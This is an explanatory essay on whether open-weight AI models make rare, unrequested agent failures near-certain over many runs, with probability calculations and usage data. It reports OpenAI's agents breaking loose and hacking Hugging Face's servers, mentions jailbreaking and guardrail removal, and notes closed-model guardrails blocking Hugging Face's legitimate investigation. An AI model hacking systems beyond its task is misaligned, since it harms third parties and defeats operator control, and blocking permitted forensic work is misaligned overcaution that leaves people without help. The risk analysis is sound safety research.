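# Open-weight AI models and the accumulation of rare agent failures

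## What the argument claims

An open-weight AI model is a model whose developer has published its trained parameters, so that anyone with suitable hardware can copy, alter and run it. The parameters, or weights, are the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and they hold whatever the model has learned. Someone who downloads the weights therefore has the model itself, and needs no account with the company that made it. (The term overlaps with "open source", which refers to public source code. A model can be both.)

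With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and customers send requests over the internet. A provider is a company that runs a model for customers on its own computers. It can watch what customers do with the model, change the model, or withdraw it. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026), Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, compares a model to a helper. He says some companies control a customer's dealings with the helper, while others let the customer take it home. Open-weight models often have providers too, because many customers would rather rent a hosted copy than buy the hardware, but each provider controls only the copies on its own machines.

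On its own, a model takes in text and returns text. It becomes an agent when someone connects it to a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The harness passes the model a task, and the model returns a command, such as to open a file or send a message. The harness carries out the command and passes back the result. This cycle repeats, sometimes for hours, with no person approving each step. A run is one agent working on one task from start to stop. The operator is whoever starts the agent, whether a company or an individual. An operator who has downloaded a model and has a computer to run it on doesn't depend on the provider during a run, while an operator using a closed model depends on the provider throughout.

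In the simplest version of the argument, such an agent does something seriously harmful and unrequested in one run out of ten million. Testers will very probably never see it happen. But if people around the world keep running the model for years, the failure will eventually occur on somebody's machine, and no company will be able to recall the model when it does.

### Agent failure and misuse

The worry concerns agent failures, which are harmful actions by an agent that its operator neither asked for nor wanted. Misuse is different because a person intends the harm and uses a model to cause it. For example, Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that people had used its closed model Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". It banned the accounts and reported them, according to CBS News.

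One example of an agent failure happened at OpenAI the same summer. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), agents inside the company got onto the internet and in July began hacking other firms. The three writers are campaigning against superhuman AI and tell the story to that end, but CBS News also reports the central event, that OpenAI's agents hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was the operator, and nobody there had wanted its agents to break into Hugging Face.

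The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction, putting malicious use in one category and malfunctions, including loss of control, in another. The distinction affects which runs count as chances for harm. Only people who want to do harm can misuse a model, and most people don't want to. An agent can fail without anyone intending harm, so every run counts, including routine office work. However, a person who wants to do harm will keep trying until something works, whereas an agent with a harmless task may fail very rarely.

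### The premises

Set out in full, the argument has five premises.

1. Copies persist. Once a developer has published the weights, other people hold copies that the developer cannot find or recall.
2. Nobody can cap the number of operators, or the number of runs they start.
3. Each run carries some small chance of a serious agent failure.
4. Nobody can withdraw the model after the first serious failure, so the runs go on.
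5. A small chance, repeated often enough, comes close to certainty.

From these it follows that a serious failure, somewhere, is nearly certain.

Once a model is published, copies persist, and nobody can limit how many times it is run or withdraw it. This is true of harmless and dangerous models alike. Andrew Dickson (2025), in *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*, gives an example of how easily weights spread. In early 2023 Meta gave selected researchers access to the weights of an early Llama model under a non-commercial licence. Within a week somebody had posted a downloadable copy on the message board 4chan. Dickson also notes that decades of law against pirated films and software have largely failed to keep people from getting them.

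These facts are limited evidence of how much a released model is used. A copy can persist on a disk without ever being used. A commenter on Dickson's post also observed that published weights give weak actors access to a model but not the computing power to run it, so the world's stock of hardware puts some limit on the number of runs, though no single person or company sets that limit. The actual number of runs has to be measured.

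The chance of failure in each run is also an empirical question, and it can't be inferred from the fact that a model's weights have been published. It may vary greatly between harnesses and between operators. For some kinds of failure it may be zero, in which case no number of runs will produce one.

The fifth premise is a mathematical principle, the law of truly large numbers: given enough opportunities, any outrageous thing can happen. econjared's newsletter post *All Those Glitches and the Law of Truly Large Numbers* (2026) takes the law from the statistician David Hand and adds two cautions that also apply here. A very likely event is still not certain, and the textbook examples assume independent trials, like spins of a roulette wheel. Runs of the same model share its faults, so their independence is an assumption that needs defending.

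The fourth premise does not affect the likelihood of the first serious failure, which is the same whether or not anyone could withdraw the model afterwards. A closed model with the same failure rate and number of runs would be just as likely to have a first serious failure. However, its provider may notice smaller failures and act on them before a serious one occurs, and can prevent later ones. Anyone who aims the argument at open weights in particular has to rely on these advantages or show that open-weight models are run more often or less carefully than closed ones.

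The conclusion also leaves open how bad the failure will be. A "serious" failure could be a wiped company database, which would be disastrous for that company but have little effect on anyone else.

### What its proponents have written

Dickson comes closest to the argument, in two posts on the forum LessWrong. He starts with AI control, the branch of safety research that looks for ways to keep a possibly misaligned model from doing damage. He notes that nearly all of this research assumes an operator who wants to stay in control and will take at least basic precautions. He thinks this assumption could prove false in two ways. States or leading laboratories might abandon caution in a race with each other, or individuals and organisations might build powerful systems "in the wild", on top of open-weight models, without any precautions. He thinks the second may be far more likely, since even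 a laboratory in a race has the money and the motive to keep some safeguards.

He makes his claim about a single failure while explaining why restrictions on open models would have to be global. Once models can work alone on long tasks and do AI research to improve their own abilities, he writes, even one loss of control, anywhere, could be catastrophic for the whole world. The claim depends on models having those abilities, and he is not claiming that a mishap with any present-day agent would cause such a catastrophe.

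One sentence in the 2025 post closely resembles the fifth premise. Dickson thinks it likely that people will attempt every possible use of AI agents "at least once, by someone, somewhere in the world", however risky. But this claim is about what people are willing to try. His example is ChaosGPT, an April 2023 project in which an anonymous developer gave a primitive agent harness the goals of destroying humanity, establishing global dominance and attaining immortality. Nothing serious came of it, and any harm would have been what the developer asked for, so this is a case of misuse. Dickson does not argue that a model with some fixed chance of failing per run must eventually fail in the hands of a careful, well-meaning operator.

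He also claims that as long as the public has access to even one powerful open model, the risk of losing control is roughly the same as if every model of that class were open. If he is right, the first release in a class creates nearly all the risk and later ones add very little, which is a problem for anyone who wants to judge a release by the risk it adds.

The second post, Dickson's *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* (2026), replies to an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Dickson complains that Amodei wrote nearly 20,000 words on the dangers of AI without mentioning open models. He argues that these models defeat most of Amodei's proposed defences because users can strip out the guardrails by further training, nobody can monitor a model that runs on the user's own hardware, and bad actors have access from the first day. He also repeats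 the point about control, that a great variety of operators will deploy open models across the world, many of them with few defences or none. Much of the rest concerns misuse, namely biological weapons and authoritarian surveillance. Of the three obstacles, the lack of monitoring bears most directly on agent failures, because an operator who means no harm has less reason to strip out guardrails but may still not monitor the model.

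*You can't patch yesterday's AI* (Mcmurchie, 2026), a November post, makes the accumulation step most plainly. Adam Mcmurchie begins with how easily he could jailbreak old models, or get them to ignore their safety training. He argues that later safety advances do not reach models already released, while some dangerous abilities, above all in biology, will be as deadly in 2035 as they are now. He expects open equivalents of today's best closed models before long. Nuclear weapons have stayed unused among a few states, he argues, but with millions or billions of individuals the unlikely becomes inevitable. His argument has the same structure as the five premises, with people in place of runs. He explicitly sets alignment aside and writes about a rising probability of malicious use. He also lists what might go wrong, including hundreds of planes crashing in a day, but labels the list as guessing.

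None of the three posts states the whole argument. Dickson says that copies of a model persist, that nobody counts their operators, and that the copies cannot be recalled. He also makes a claim about severity. Mcmurchie makes the accumulation argument, but about misuse. The full argument is a reconstruction that combines these points with a failure rate, which neither author supplies.

Dickson calls open source software one of humanity's most valuable public goods and says he does not support regulating open source AI today.

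### "Mainly a labs problem"

In August 2024 Dickson spent a week at Constellation, a research centre, and asked several leading control researchers why they paid so little attention to open models. The most common answer was that the best closed models are far enough ahead that any loss of control will appear first inside a laboratory, giving the world time to react before open models catch up. Dickson calls this the view that loss of control is "mainly a labs problem". He says it assumes that once the warning comes, developers will stop publishing such models, or somebody will force them to stop.

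Dickson has four objections. Laboratories are secretive and profit-seeking and might not report what they find. Researchers have not agreed on what would count as a serious warning. Some developers would keep publishing regardless, and one is enough. Lawmakers have made no commitment to step in, and even the modest provisions on open models in SB 1047, a Californian bill, met massive resistance from the industry. On the third point he quotes Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who argued in 2024 that open models should be significantly less prone to harm that the people running them do not intend, because so many people can scrutinise them. If Zuckerberg is right, openness lowers the failure rate even while it raises the number of runs, and Dickson does not really answer this point in his post.

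Events in the summer of 2026 partly tested the secrecy objection. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, agents began to break loose inside OpenAI in May, the company gave a half-candid account at the end of July, and outsiders learned only in August that matters were much worse than the first announcements implied. So the warning became public, but it was incomplete and came about two to three months late.

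A delay of that length matters more than it used to, because the lead has shrunk. In 2025 Dickson relied on an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models trailed closed ones by about a year, with a range of 5 to 22 months. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports newer figures from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which compared models on 70 tests of specific cybersecurity skills. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. These tests measure hacking skill, not how often either kind of model fails its operator. But the "labs problem" view depends on having time to react, and a few months is little time to agree on a halt. It is also unclear who would agree to one. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft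 and NVIDIA, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights.

Another commenter on Dickson's post pointed out a weakness he did not list, which is that a published model can gain abilities later. Llama 3 405B came out in July 2024 as an ordinary language model. By February 2025, anyone could cheaply turn it into one that reasons at length, using about a thousand worked examples. A halt to new releases would not affect the models already published, some of which may still become more capable.

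Dickson's second post quotes a bolder version of this view from Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo allows that a minor laboratory may publish a dangerous model in 2028, but says that by then an "army of superintelligences" would find and shut down any terrorists who used it. He adds that he is not confident. Dickson replies that this would require worldwide surveillance of nearly everyone who uses open models, within about two years. Preventing agent failures this way would require even more, because terrorists at least do suspicious things beforehand, while the operator of an agent that is about to fail looks like any other user.

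Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI control at Redwood Research, gave Dickson a more modest answer in the comments under the 2025 post. He wrote that he researches techniques for developers who want to reduce the risk, which does not commit him to believing that all developers will use them. (Dickson quotes him doubting that proof of misbehaviour would persuade developers to slow down.) But he disagreed with Dickson, arguing that the world is better off if some developers, preferably the more powerful ones, have their models under control, even while others run misaligned models without safeguards. He reasoned that the controlled models can defend against attacks from the uncontrolled ones and compete with them for resources and in research.

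Shlegeris disputes the consequences of a failure, not the near-certainty that one will happen somewhere. He argues that a world with strong defenders might absorb a failure that would ruin a world without them. That seems right for harms that take time, such as an intrusion that spreads from network to network, but much less so for harm that is complete before a defender learns of it. The response to the attack on Hugging Face is a small example of such a defence. The company wanted to use advanced closed models to investigate, but their guardrails blocked the reverse engineering as though it were an attack, so, CBS News reports, it used open-weight models instead. However, investigating a break-in afterwards is much easier than preventing one.

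## From a small chance per run to near-certainty

The fifth premise, that a small chance repeated often enough comes close to certainty, can be stated exactly. Let p be the failure rate, the probability that one run contains a given kind of agent failure. Let N be the exposure, the total number of times all operators run a model over its life. The values of p and N below are illustrations, not measurements of real models.

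One run passes without a failure with probability 1 − p. If runs are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't change the odds in any other, then two runs both pass without a failure with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and N runs do so with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one failure is the rest:

1 − (1 − p)^N

When p is small, 1 − (1 − p)^N is almost exactly equal to 1 − e^(−pN), where e is about 2.718, because the natural logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p. This approximation depends only on the product pN, which is the expected number of failures, meaning the average if the model's whole life were repeated many times. A model that fails once in a million runs and receives a million runs has the same 63% chance of at least one failure as a model that fails once in a billion runs and receives a billion.

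Illustrative chance of at least one failure, for independent runs:

| Failure rate (p) | 1 million runs | 10 million runs | 100 million runs | 1 billion runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 million | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 million | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

When the expected number of failures is well below one, the chance of at least one failure is roughly equal to it, so 0.1 expected failures means a chance of about 10%. The chance reaches 50% at 0.7 expected failures, 95% at 3 and 99% at 4.6. In the simplest version of the argument, the agent fails once in ten million runs, so it would have a 95% chance of failing at least once in about 30 million runs.

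### Use that fades

Using a single p assumes that every run has the same chance of failing. If the rates differ, with p1 for the first run, p2 for the second, and so on, the chance that none of them fails is (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × …, and the chance of at least one failure is 1 minus that product. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) apply this formula to queries, or single requests, to deployed language models, and call the chance of at least one failure the aggregate risk. They note that a test set usually holds hundreds or thousands of queries, while a deployed model may answer billions a day. In their simulations of up to 500,000 requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances, the aggregate risk could be high even when no single request was likely to succeed. Such requests are deliberate misuse, but the same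 arithmetic applies to unintended failures.

If S is the sum of the failure rates for all the runs, the product is close to e^(−S), so the chance of at least one failure is close to 1 − e^(−S). S can be calculated by multiplying each day's failure rate by that day's number of runs, then adding the results over the model's life. S is still the expected number of failures, but it now accounts for changes in use and for changes in p as operators connect the same weights to new tools.

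Even if published weights last for ever, that does not by itself make a failure certain. The Borel–Cantelli lemma, a pair of results in probability theory, gives the condition. If S, the sum of the failure probabilities over all runs, stays finite however long one waits, then with probability 1 only a finite number of failures ever occur. If the runs are also independent, there is a chance of about e^(−S) that none ever does. If S grows without limit and the runs are independent, failures are certain to keep recurring for ever.

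A Poisson process, a standard model of independent events whose rate may change from day to day, gives the same answer in terms of time. Here the daily rate is the chance of failure per run multiplied by the number of runs that day. The chance of no failure over a period is e raised to minus the sum of the daily rates. When people stop running the model, the rate is zero, even if every copy still exists.

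During the Cold War, the Stanford cryptographer Martin Hellman made the same kind of argument about nuclear deterrence in *Nuclear War*. He begins with Russian roulette. Someone who plays once a day, with one bullet in 600 chambers, has roughly a 5% chance of dying in the first month, and adding chambers only delays the death. Hellman then counts every small war, false alert and stray missile as a pull of the trigger, and concludes that over a century the small chances make nuclear war "virtually inevitable". He adds that cutting the world's arsenals from 50,000 weapons to 25,000 would not change this.

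He is right if the pulls continue at a steady rate and each has at least some fixed chance of firing, because lowering that chance only lengthens the wait. The conclusion no longer follows if the yearly chance keeps shrinking fast enough that the sum of the chances over all years is finite. Steady exposure is a reasonable assumption for weapons that states keep ready every day, but less so for a language model, because somebody has to choose that model for a task and people often have a newer one available.

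Suppose operators start 100,000 runs a day and p is 1 in 100 million. Ten years at that rate gives 365 million runs. The expected number of failures is then 3.65, and the chance of at least one is 97%.

Now suppose that use starts at the same level but halves every 180 days. The total over all future time is 100,000 × 180 ÷ 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2), or about 26 million runs. The expected number of failures is 0.26, and the chance of at least one is 23%. About three quarters of the runs take place in the first year. After ten years the model is run about once every thirteen days, and only about twenty more runs will ever take place. Even if many people still have copies by then, this adds almost nothing to the risk.

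The result is sensitive to the half-life. With the same starting level and p, the chance would reach 95% if use halved only every 5.7 years.

Some kinds of decline still satisfy the condition for certainty. Suppose the model receives 36.5 million runs in its first year, half as many in the second, a third as many in the third, a quarter as many in the fourth, and so on. The total number of runs grows without limit, so a failure is certain eventually. But the chance is only 66% after ten years, and it takes about 2,000 years to reach 95%. For any practical decision, the expected number of failures over a stated period is much more useful than what happens over infinite time.

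Changes in p can have the same effect as changes in use. If operators ran the model 100,000 times a day forever, but better harnesses halved the failure rate each year, the expected number of failures over all time would be 0.73, and the chance of at least one would be 52%. p can also rise, because an operator can give an old model wider permissions than anyone gave it when it was new.

Declining use of one model is less reassuring when people are moving to another open-weight model. If failures were independent, twelve successive models with the same p and 180-day half-life as in the example would together have 3.1 expected failures and a 96% chance of at least one. A failure can therefore be nearly certain somewhere among open-weight models as a class without being nearly certain for any one of them.

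### An unknown failure rate

All these calculations treat p as known. In practice, an assessor has only a degree of belief, or credence, in each of several possible values, and this uncertainty can change the answer a great deal.

Suppose the assessor has 10% credence that p is 1 in a million and 90% credence that the model can't fail in this way, so that p is zero. If p is 1 in a million, 100 million runs will produce 100 failures on average, and at least one is practically certain. If p is zero, there will be none, so the assessor's overall probability of at least one failure is 10%.

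Averaging the two values of p before applying the formula overstates the chance of at least one failure by a factor of ten. The average p is 1 in 10 million, which gives a chance of 99.995%. That average is correct, and so is the expected number of failures it implies, which is 10. But this expected number combines a one-in-ten chance of about 100 failures with a nine-in-ten chance of none.

When all runs share an uncertain failure rate p, putting the average p into the formula can overstate the chance of at least one failure but never understate it. The chance of no failure, (1 − p)^N, falls steeply at first as p rises and then flattens out. For a curve of that shape, the average of its values is never less than its value at the average p (a case of Jensen's inequality), so the chance of no failure is at least as high as the formula implies.

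Known variation between runs does not weaken the argument in the way that doubt about all the runs at once does. The assessor might know that one run in ten has a failure rate of 1 in a million, perhaps because a tenth of operators use a faulty harness, and that the other runs cannot fail. The average p would again be 1 in 10 million, but 10 million runs would certainly use the faulty harness. The expected number of failures would be 10, and the figure of 99.995% would be right.

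Engineers who certify aircraft software have the same problem, though they hope to show that no failure will occur. According to Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, the requirement for commercial aircraft is that nobody should expect a catastrophic failure in the entire lifetime of all aircraft of one type. That can mean 100 million to a billion flights, while test flights before certification might number only a thousand. They write the chance of surviving n flights as

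(credence in no faults) + (credence in some fault) × (1 − p)^n

where p is the failure rate if the software does have a fault. The second term shrinks towards zero as the flights accumulate, but the first doesn't depend on n at all. If an assessor is justified in 90% credence that the software has no fault of the relevant kind, then the chance of a failure cannot exceed 10%, however many flights there are.

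The calculation doesn't need a fault-free model's chance of failure to be exactly zero. A language model chooses its words partly at random, and few outputs have a probability of exactly zero, so a model may never be entirely free of faults. Experiments by Jones and colleagues give this some support, since a request that a model nearly always refused would sometimes produce useful instructions if they repeated it often enough. But if the assessor replaced zero with 1 in a trillion, 100 million runs would add only 0.0001 expected failures, and the chance would still be about 10%. The protection is temporary, though, because a trillion runs would add about one expected failure.

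An assessor with no firm view of p might treat six values as equally likely, from 1 in a million down to 1 in 100 billion, each ten times smaller than the last. The chance of at least one failure is then 46% over 100 million runs and 62% over a billion. Putting the average p into the formula would give near-certainty in both cases. With the six values, the chance rises by only about 17 percentage points for each tenfold increase in runs, until there are enough runs to make a failure likely even at the lowest rate.

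Experience should change these credences. In the two-value example, five million runs without a failure would cut the assessor's 10% credence in a rate of 1 in a million to less than 0.1%, because that rate would produce five failures on average. This assumes that somebody would have noticed any failures. But the low figure depends on ruling out every rate between zero and 1 in a million, which few assessors could justify.

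When an assessor can justify only part of a prior distribution (the credences held before testing), software reliability researchers look for the distribution that agrees with that part and gives the least reassuring answer. Rushby and colleagues cite a proof that, for an assessor with a fixed credence in zero faults, the worst case puts all the remaining credence on a single failure rate. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends this approach to an assessor who can say only how likely p is to lie in each of several ranges.

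The worst single rate is one that testing would probably miss and later use would probably reveal. Suppose the assessor has 90% credence in a rate of zero and cannot say where above zero the other 10% should go. The model has completed a million runs without a failure, and 100 million more are to come. The worst rate is then about 1 in 21 million. At that rate, the expected number of failures is only 0.05 in the first million runs but nearly 5 in the next 100 million, so the clean record is hardly evidence against it. If the whole 10% is placed on that rate, the million clean runs lower the chance of a future failure only from 10% to 9.5%.

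Software certifiers need this worst case because a claim of safety has to hold even there. But to claim that a failure is nearly certain, someone must show that its chance stays close to 1 even at the lowest failure rates the evidence allows.

### Failures that arrive together

Copies of one model have identical weights and therefore identical faults, but their failures can still be independent once p is fixed. For example, two copies can work on unrelated tasks, and each can fail or not regardless of the other. Because the copies share the same faults, one unknown p applies to all of them, which is the uncertainty just described.

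Runs can also be dependent because something outside the model triggers the fault in many of them at once. For example, a model might mistake a particular error message for permission to delete old backups. If no software produced that message for years and then an update to a popular package introduced it, hundreds of agents run by unconnected operators could delete backups in the same week. A change to a widely used harness or a web page that many agents read could have the same effect.

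Ordinary software has a version of this problem. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, describe failure regions, sets of inputs on which a program fails. A series of related inputs can fall within such a region and cause several failures close together. Salako and Zhao say that engineers usually justify assuming independence by arguing that demands on the system are rare and that its state resets between them. An agent that starts each task with an empty memory resets in this sense, but the websites and software it uses do not.

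To represent clustering, Salako and Zhao use a model introduced by Klotz. It has two parameters: the failure rate p and the probability, written λ, that a failure on one run leads straight to another on the next. The chance of no failure in N runs is

(1 − p) × (1 − (1 − λ)p ÷ (1 − p))^(N − 1)

If λ equals p, a failure does not make the next one more likely, and the expression reduces to (1 − p)^N. As λ rises towards 1, the expected number of failures stays the same, but they occur in fewer, larger clusters. For small p, the chance of at least one failure is close to 1 − e^(−(1 − λ)pN).

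The ten-year example with steady use shows how large the effect can be. The expected number of failures is 3.65 in every row of this illustration:

| Chance that one failure leads straight to another (λ) | Average failures per cluster | Chance of at least one failure | Average number of failures, if there are any |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as p (independent) | 1 | 97% | 3.7 |
| 50% | 2 | 84% | 4.4 |
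| 90% | 10 | 31% | 12 |
| 99% | 100 | 4% | 102 |

Klotz's model puts runs in a single sequence, but copies of an open-weight model run side by side on separate machines, so the sequence is only a stand-in for the case of the backups. The trade-off doesn't depend on this setup, though, because the expected number of failures always equals the chance of at least one failure multiplied by the average number of failures when there is at least one. If the expected number is fixed and failures come in large batches, the chance of at least one must be small.

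Clustering thus lowers the chance of any failure but means more failures if any occur. In the bottom row, the most likely outcome is no failures, and the alternative is about a hundred, many of them close together. Which row is preferable depends on whether a hundred failures at once do more than a hundred times the harm of one.

Clustering also weakens the evidence from testing, which was the main concern of Salako and Zhao, who use a nuclear power plant's protection system as their worked example. If p is 1 in a million and runs are independent, a test of one million runs has a 37% chance of finding no failure. If each failure has a 90% chance of leading to another, with the same p, the chance of a clean test rises to 90%. Salako and Zhao conclude that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic, and Salako and Muhammad report that even small departures from independence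 can have a significant effect. So an assessor who suspects shared causes should be less willing to infer a low p from a clean test, but should also expect a given p to produce fewer separate incidents.

The chance of at least one failure can never exceed the expected number of failures, however the failures are related (Boole's inequality). If use fades as described above, the expected number is 0.26, so the chance is at most 26%. A low expected number therefore rules out near-certainty, although a high one does not by itself establish it.

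### Conditions for "nearly certain somewhere"

To cover both single failures and batches, count occasions. An occasion is one failure if failures are independent, or one triggering event if a shared cause produces many. Suppose that occasions arise independently of one another. Let T be some number of occasions, and let c be the assessor's credence that the true expected number over the model's life is at least T. The chance of at least one failure is then at least

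c × (1 − e^(−T))

For this to guarantee 95%, c must be above 95% and T at least 3, with some margin in at least one of them. A credence of 98% and 3.5 expected occasions are just enough. The ten years of steady use, with 3.65 expected failures, are also enough if the failures are independent and the assessor is at least 97.5% sure that p and N are as high as the example supposes. If the assessor is only 90% sure, the guaranteed chance falls to 88%.

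The credence c has to account for doubts about both how much people will use the model and how often it fails. Suppose an assessor is certain that people will run a model a billion times but has 20% credence that it can't fail in the relevant way. That assessor can't put the chance of such a failure above 80%. The same limit applies to an assessor who knows the failure rate exactly but has 20% credence that almost nobody will use the model.

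Being certain of an eventual failure, rather than nearly certain, requires full confidence that the expected number of independent failures grows without limit. That is possible as long as the weights survive, but it happens only if people keep running the model often enough and the failure rate does not fall too quickly.

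## How long released models are run, and what operators change

Exposure and the failure rate both depend on what people do with a model after its release. Several organisations publish usage figures, but these count downloads, text or installed copies, so the number of agent runs has to be estimated from them.

### From downloads to runs

Many open-weight models reach the public through Hugging Face. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a survey of open language models, tracks about 1,500 of them there, with more than 3 billion downloads between November 2023 and March 2026. The number of runs could be far higher or far lower than the number of downloads. A company can download a model once, copy it to a thousand machines and run it for years. An automated system may download the same file every time it starts a new server, even if no agent ever uses it. Download counts also combine models of very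 different sizes. Among the ten most downloaded text-generation models of mid-2025, *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found that some were about 400 times larger than others. The smallest are unlikely to manage a long agent task.

Derivatives, which people make by altering an existing model, are harder to count. *The ATOM Report* finds them through a tag in which the uploader names the parent model, so it misses derivatives that companies keep private or uploaders don't label. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers who build on an open-weight model inherit its flaws. The exposure for a fault in a popular model therefore includes the runs of every derivative that still has the fault.

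Usage data come closer to measuring runs. The company OpenRouter passes customers' requests to their choice of several hundred open and closed models. It logs how many tokens (pieces of words) the models read and write. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) obtained these records and estimate that they cover about 2% of the world's token use. Monthly volume grew from 2.2 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 483 trillion in the first 27 days of September 2026. They class tokens as agentic if the model's response ends with a call to a tool, such as one that runs code or reads a file. The agentic share rose from 0.3% to 76.8% over the same period.

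The open-weight share of OpenRouter's traffic has grown too. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by staff of OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, puts it at about a third of tokens in late 2025. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) puts it at about 48% of tokens for a week in April 2026, but only about 15% of spending, because open-weight models are cheap. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that by July the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had 23% of tokens. Open-weight models had at most the other 77%, because that share also includes other companies' closed models.

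Open-weight models' share of agents may be smaller than their share of tokens. Aubakirova and colleagues found that more than half of open-weight tokens in 2025 went to roleplay, such as interactive stories and conversations with fictional characters, and only 15–20% to programming. The mix has probably changed since, because agentic use across all models was still only about 12% of tokens in November 2025.

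These figures allow a very rough estimate of runs. In September 2026, OpenRouter handled about 13.7 trillion agentic tokens a day. Borri and colleagues report averages of about 48,000 tokens per agent request and 61,000 per coding request, from a sample that OpenRouter had sorted by task. At 50,000 tokens per request, that is about 275 million agentic requests a day. There were far fewer runs than requests, because the harness sends a new request after each action and a run contains many of them.

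The number of requests in a typical run is the weakest part of the estimate, so the table below gives three possibilities. It assumes that half of agentic requests go to open-weight models and that the most popular one receives a quarter of those. (In late 2025, according to Aubakirova and colleagues, no open-weight model consistently held more than about 20–25% of open-weight tokens.)

| Requests per run (assumed) | Runs a day, all open-weight models | Runs a day, most popular model |
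|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 million | 3.4 million |
| 50 | 2.8 million | 690,000 |
| 500 | 280,000 | 69,000 |

In the middle row, the most popular model would reach 30 million runs in about six weeks. That many runs would give a 95% chance of at least one failure if the failure rate is 1 in 10 million and runs are independent. Even in the bottom row, it would take only about 14 months at a steady rate. Large exposure on this platform alone is therefore plausible for a leading model, but not for most others, which split the remaining usage.

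OpenRouter has 2% of the world's tokens, but these numbers can't simply be multiplied by 50 because its customers choose among many models and may use open-weight ones much more than other people do. On the other hand, OpenRouter's data leave out models that people run on their own hardware. Aubakirova and colleagues point out that small models are the ones people most often host themselves, so total use of small models may have grown even while their share on OpenRouter fell.

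Limited evidence from businesses suggests growing use of open-weight models. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* cites a survey by the consultancy Capgemini in which nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies planned to increase their use of these models over the next year. The survey result doesn't show how much they actually run them. More concretely, Revolut, a European bank, moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models and says its coding costs fell by 90%. Engineers who work with coding agents can start many runs a day, and at a tenth of the price they have less reason to limit them.

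Counting harness installations would not establish how much a given model is run, either. OpenClaw, for example, is a harness that people install on their own computers and connect to a model of their choice. One installation might be idle while another starts thousands of runs, and the count doesn't show which model each one uses.

### How quickly use fades

When better models appear, older ones lose their share of traffic within months. Aubakirova and colleagues found that two DeepSeek models, V3 and R1, accounted for more than half of open-weight tokens early in their study, which covers the year to November 2025. By the end, five to seven models shared most of the traffic. MiniMax, a new developer, went from no use to substantial use in one quarter. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) found a similar change in a year of requests to hosted models. DeepSeek-V3-0324 and R1 dominated the early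 months, then lost share to newer models such as Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek's own V3.2.

However, a model can lose most of its share of traffic without being used less. OpenRouter handled about 25 times as many tokens a day in September 2026 as a year earlier, so a model whose share fell from 25% to 1% over that year would still have processed about as many tokens a day. In Taboga's figures, the share held by the four American laboratories' closed models fell from 64% to 23% between January 2025 and July 2026, while their weekly use rose nearly fortyfold, from 0.34 trillion tokens to 13.2 trillion. The models in that group changed, so these figures don't show that any one of them lasted. Requests have also become longer, so a steady number of tokens represents a falling number of requests.

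Scientific papers provide a longer record. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) estimates how many papers each year used each of 62 language models, all released from 2019 onwards, as part of their method. Use of 57 of the models rose, peaked and then declined. Models from 2019 peaked about four years after release, and those from 2023 after about a year and a half. A model's lifespan, defined as the time its use stays above half its peak, shrank by 23% with each later year of release. Release date explained most of the differences between models, and whether a model had open weights explained very little more.

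By a rough calculation from the curves in the paper, use takes a little under three years to fall to half its peak for the 2019 models and about one year for the 2023 models. The second figure is partly extrapolated because the data stop in 2025. A half-life of one year lies between the 180 days and the 5.7 years of the earlier examples, and with the same starting use and failure rate it would give a 41% chance of at least one failure.

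Agent use may fade faster than this, because papers appear months after the work they describe, and because scientists have good reason to finish a study with the model they started with, while a programmer can switch in an afternoon. But it may also fade more slowly. Trišović had to leave out models whose use was still rising, which makes lifespans look shorter than they are, and researchers may stop citing a model once it becomes a standard part of their software. The curves are also parabolas, which fall to zero, so they can't show whether a small amount of use continues for many years.

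### Old models that stay in use

*Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence about that remainder. Ollama is a program for running models on one's own computer or a rented server. It has no built-in password protection, and some people leave it open to the internet. Xu and colleagues searched for these open servers every day from February 2025 to February 2026, found about 13,000 on an average day, and recorded which models each had installed.

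The median model name appeared on only 18 of the 362 days with data, but the default versions of Llama 3 and Mistral appeared on 360. Llama 3 remained installed on some machines even though Meta had released Llama 3.1 and 3.2 before the study began. Over the year, Llama 3 accounted for 2.8% of all sightings of installed models, compared with 3.5% for the default version of Llama 3.2.

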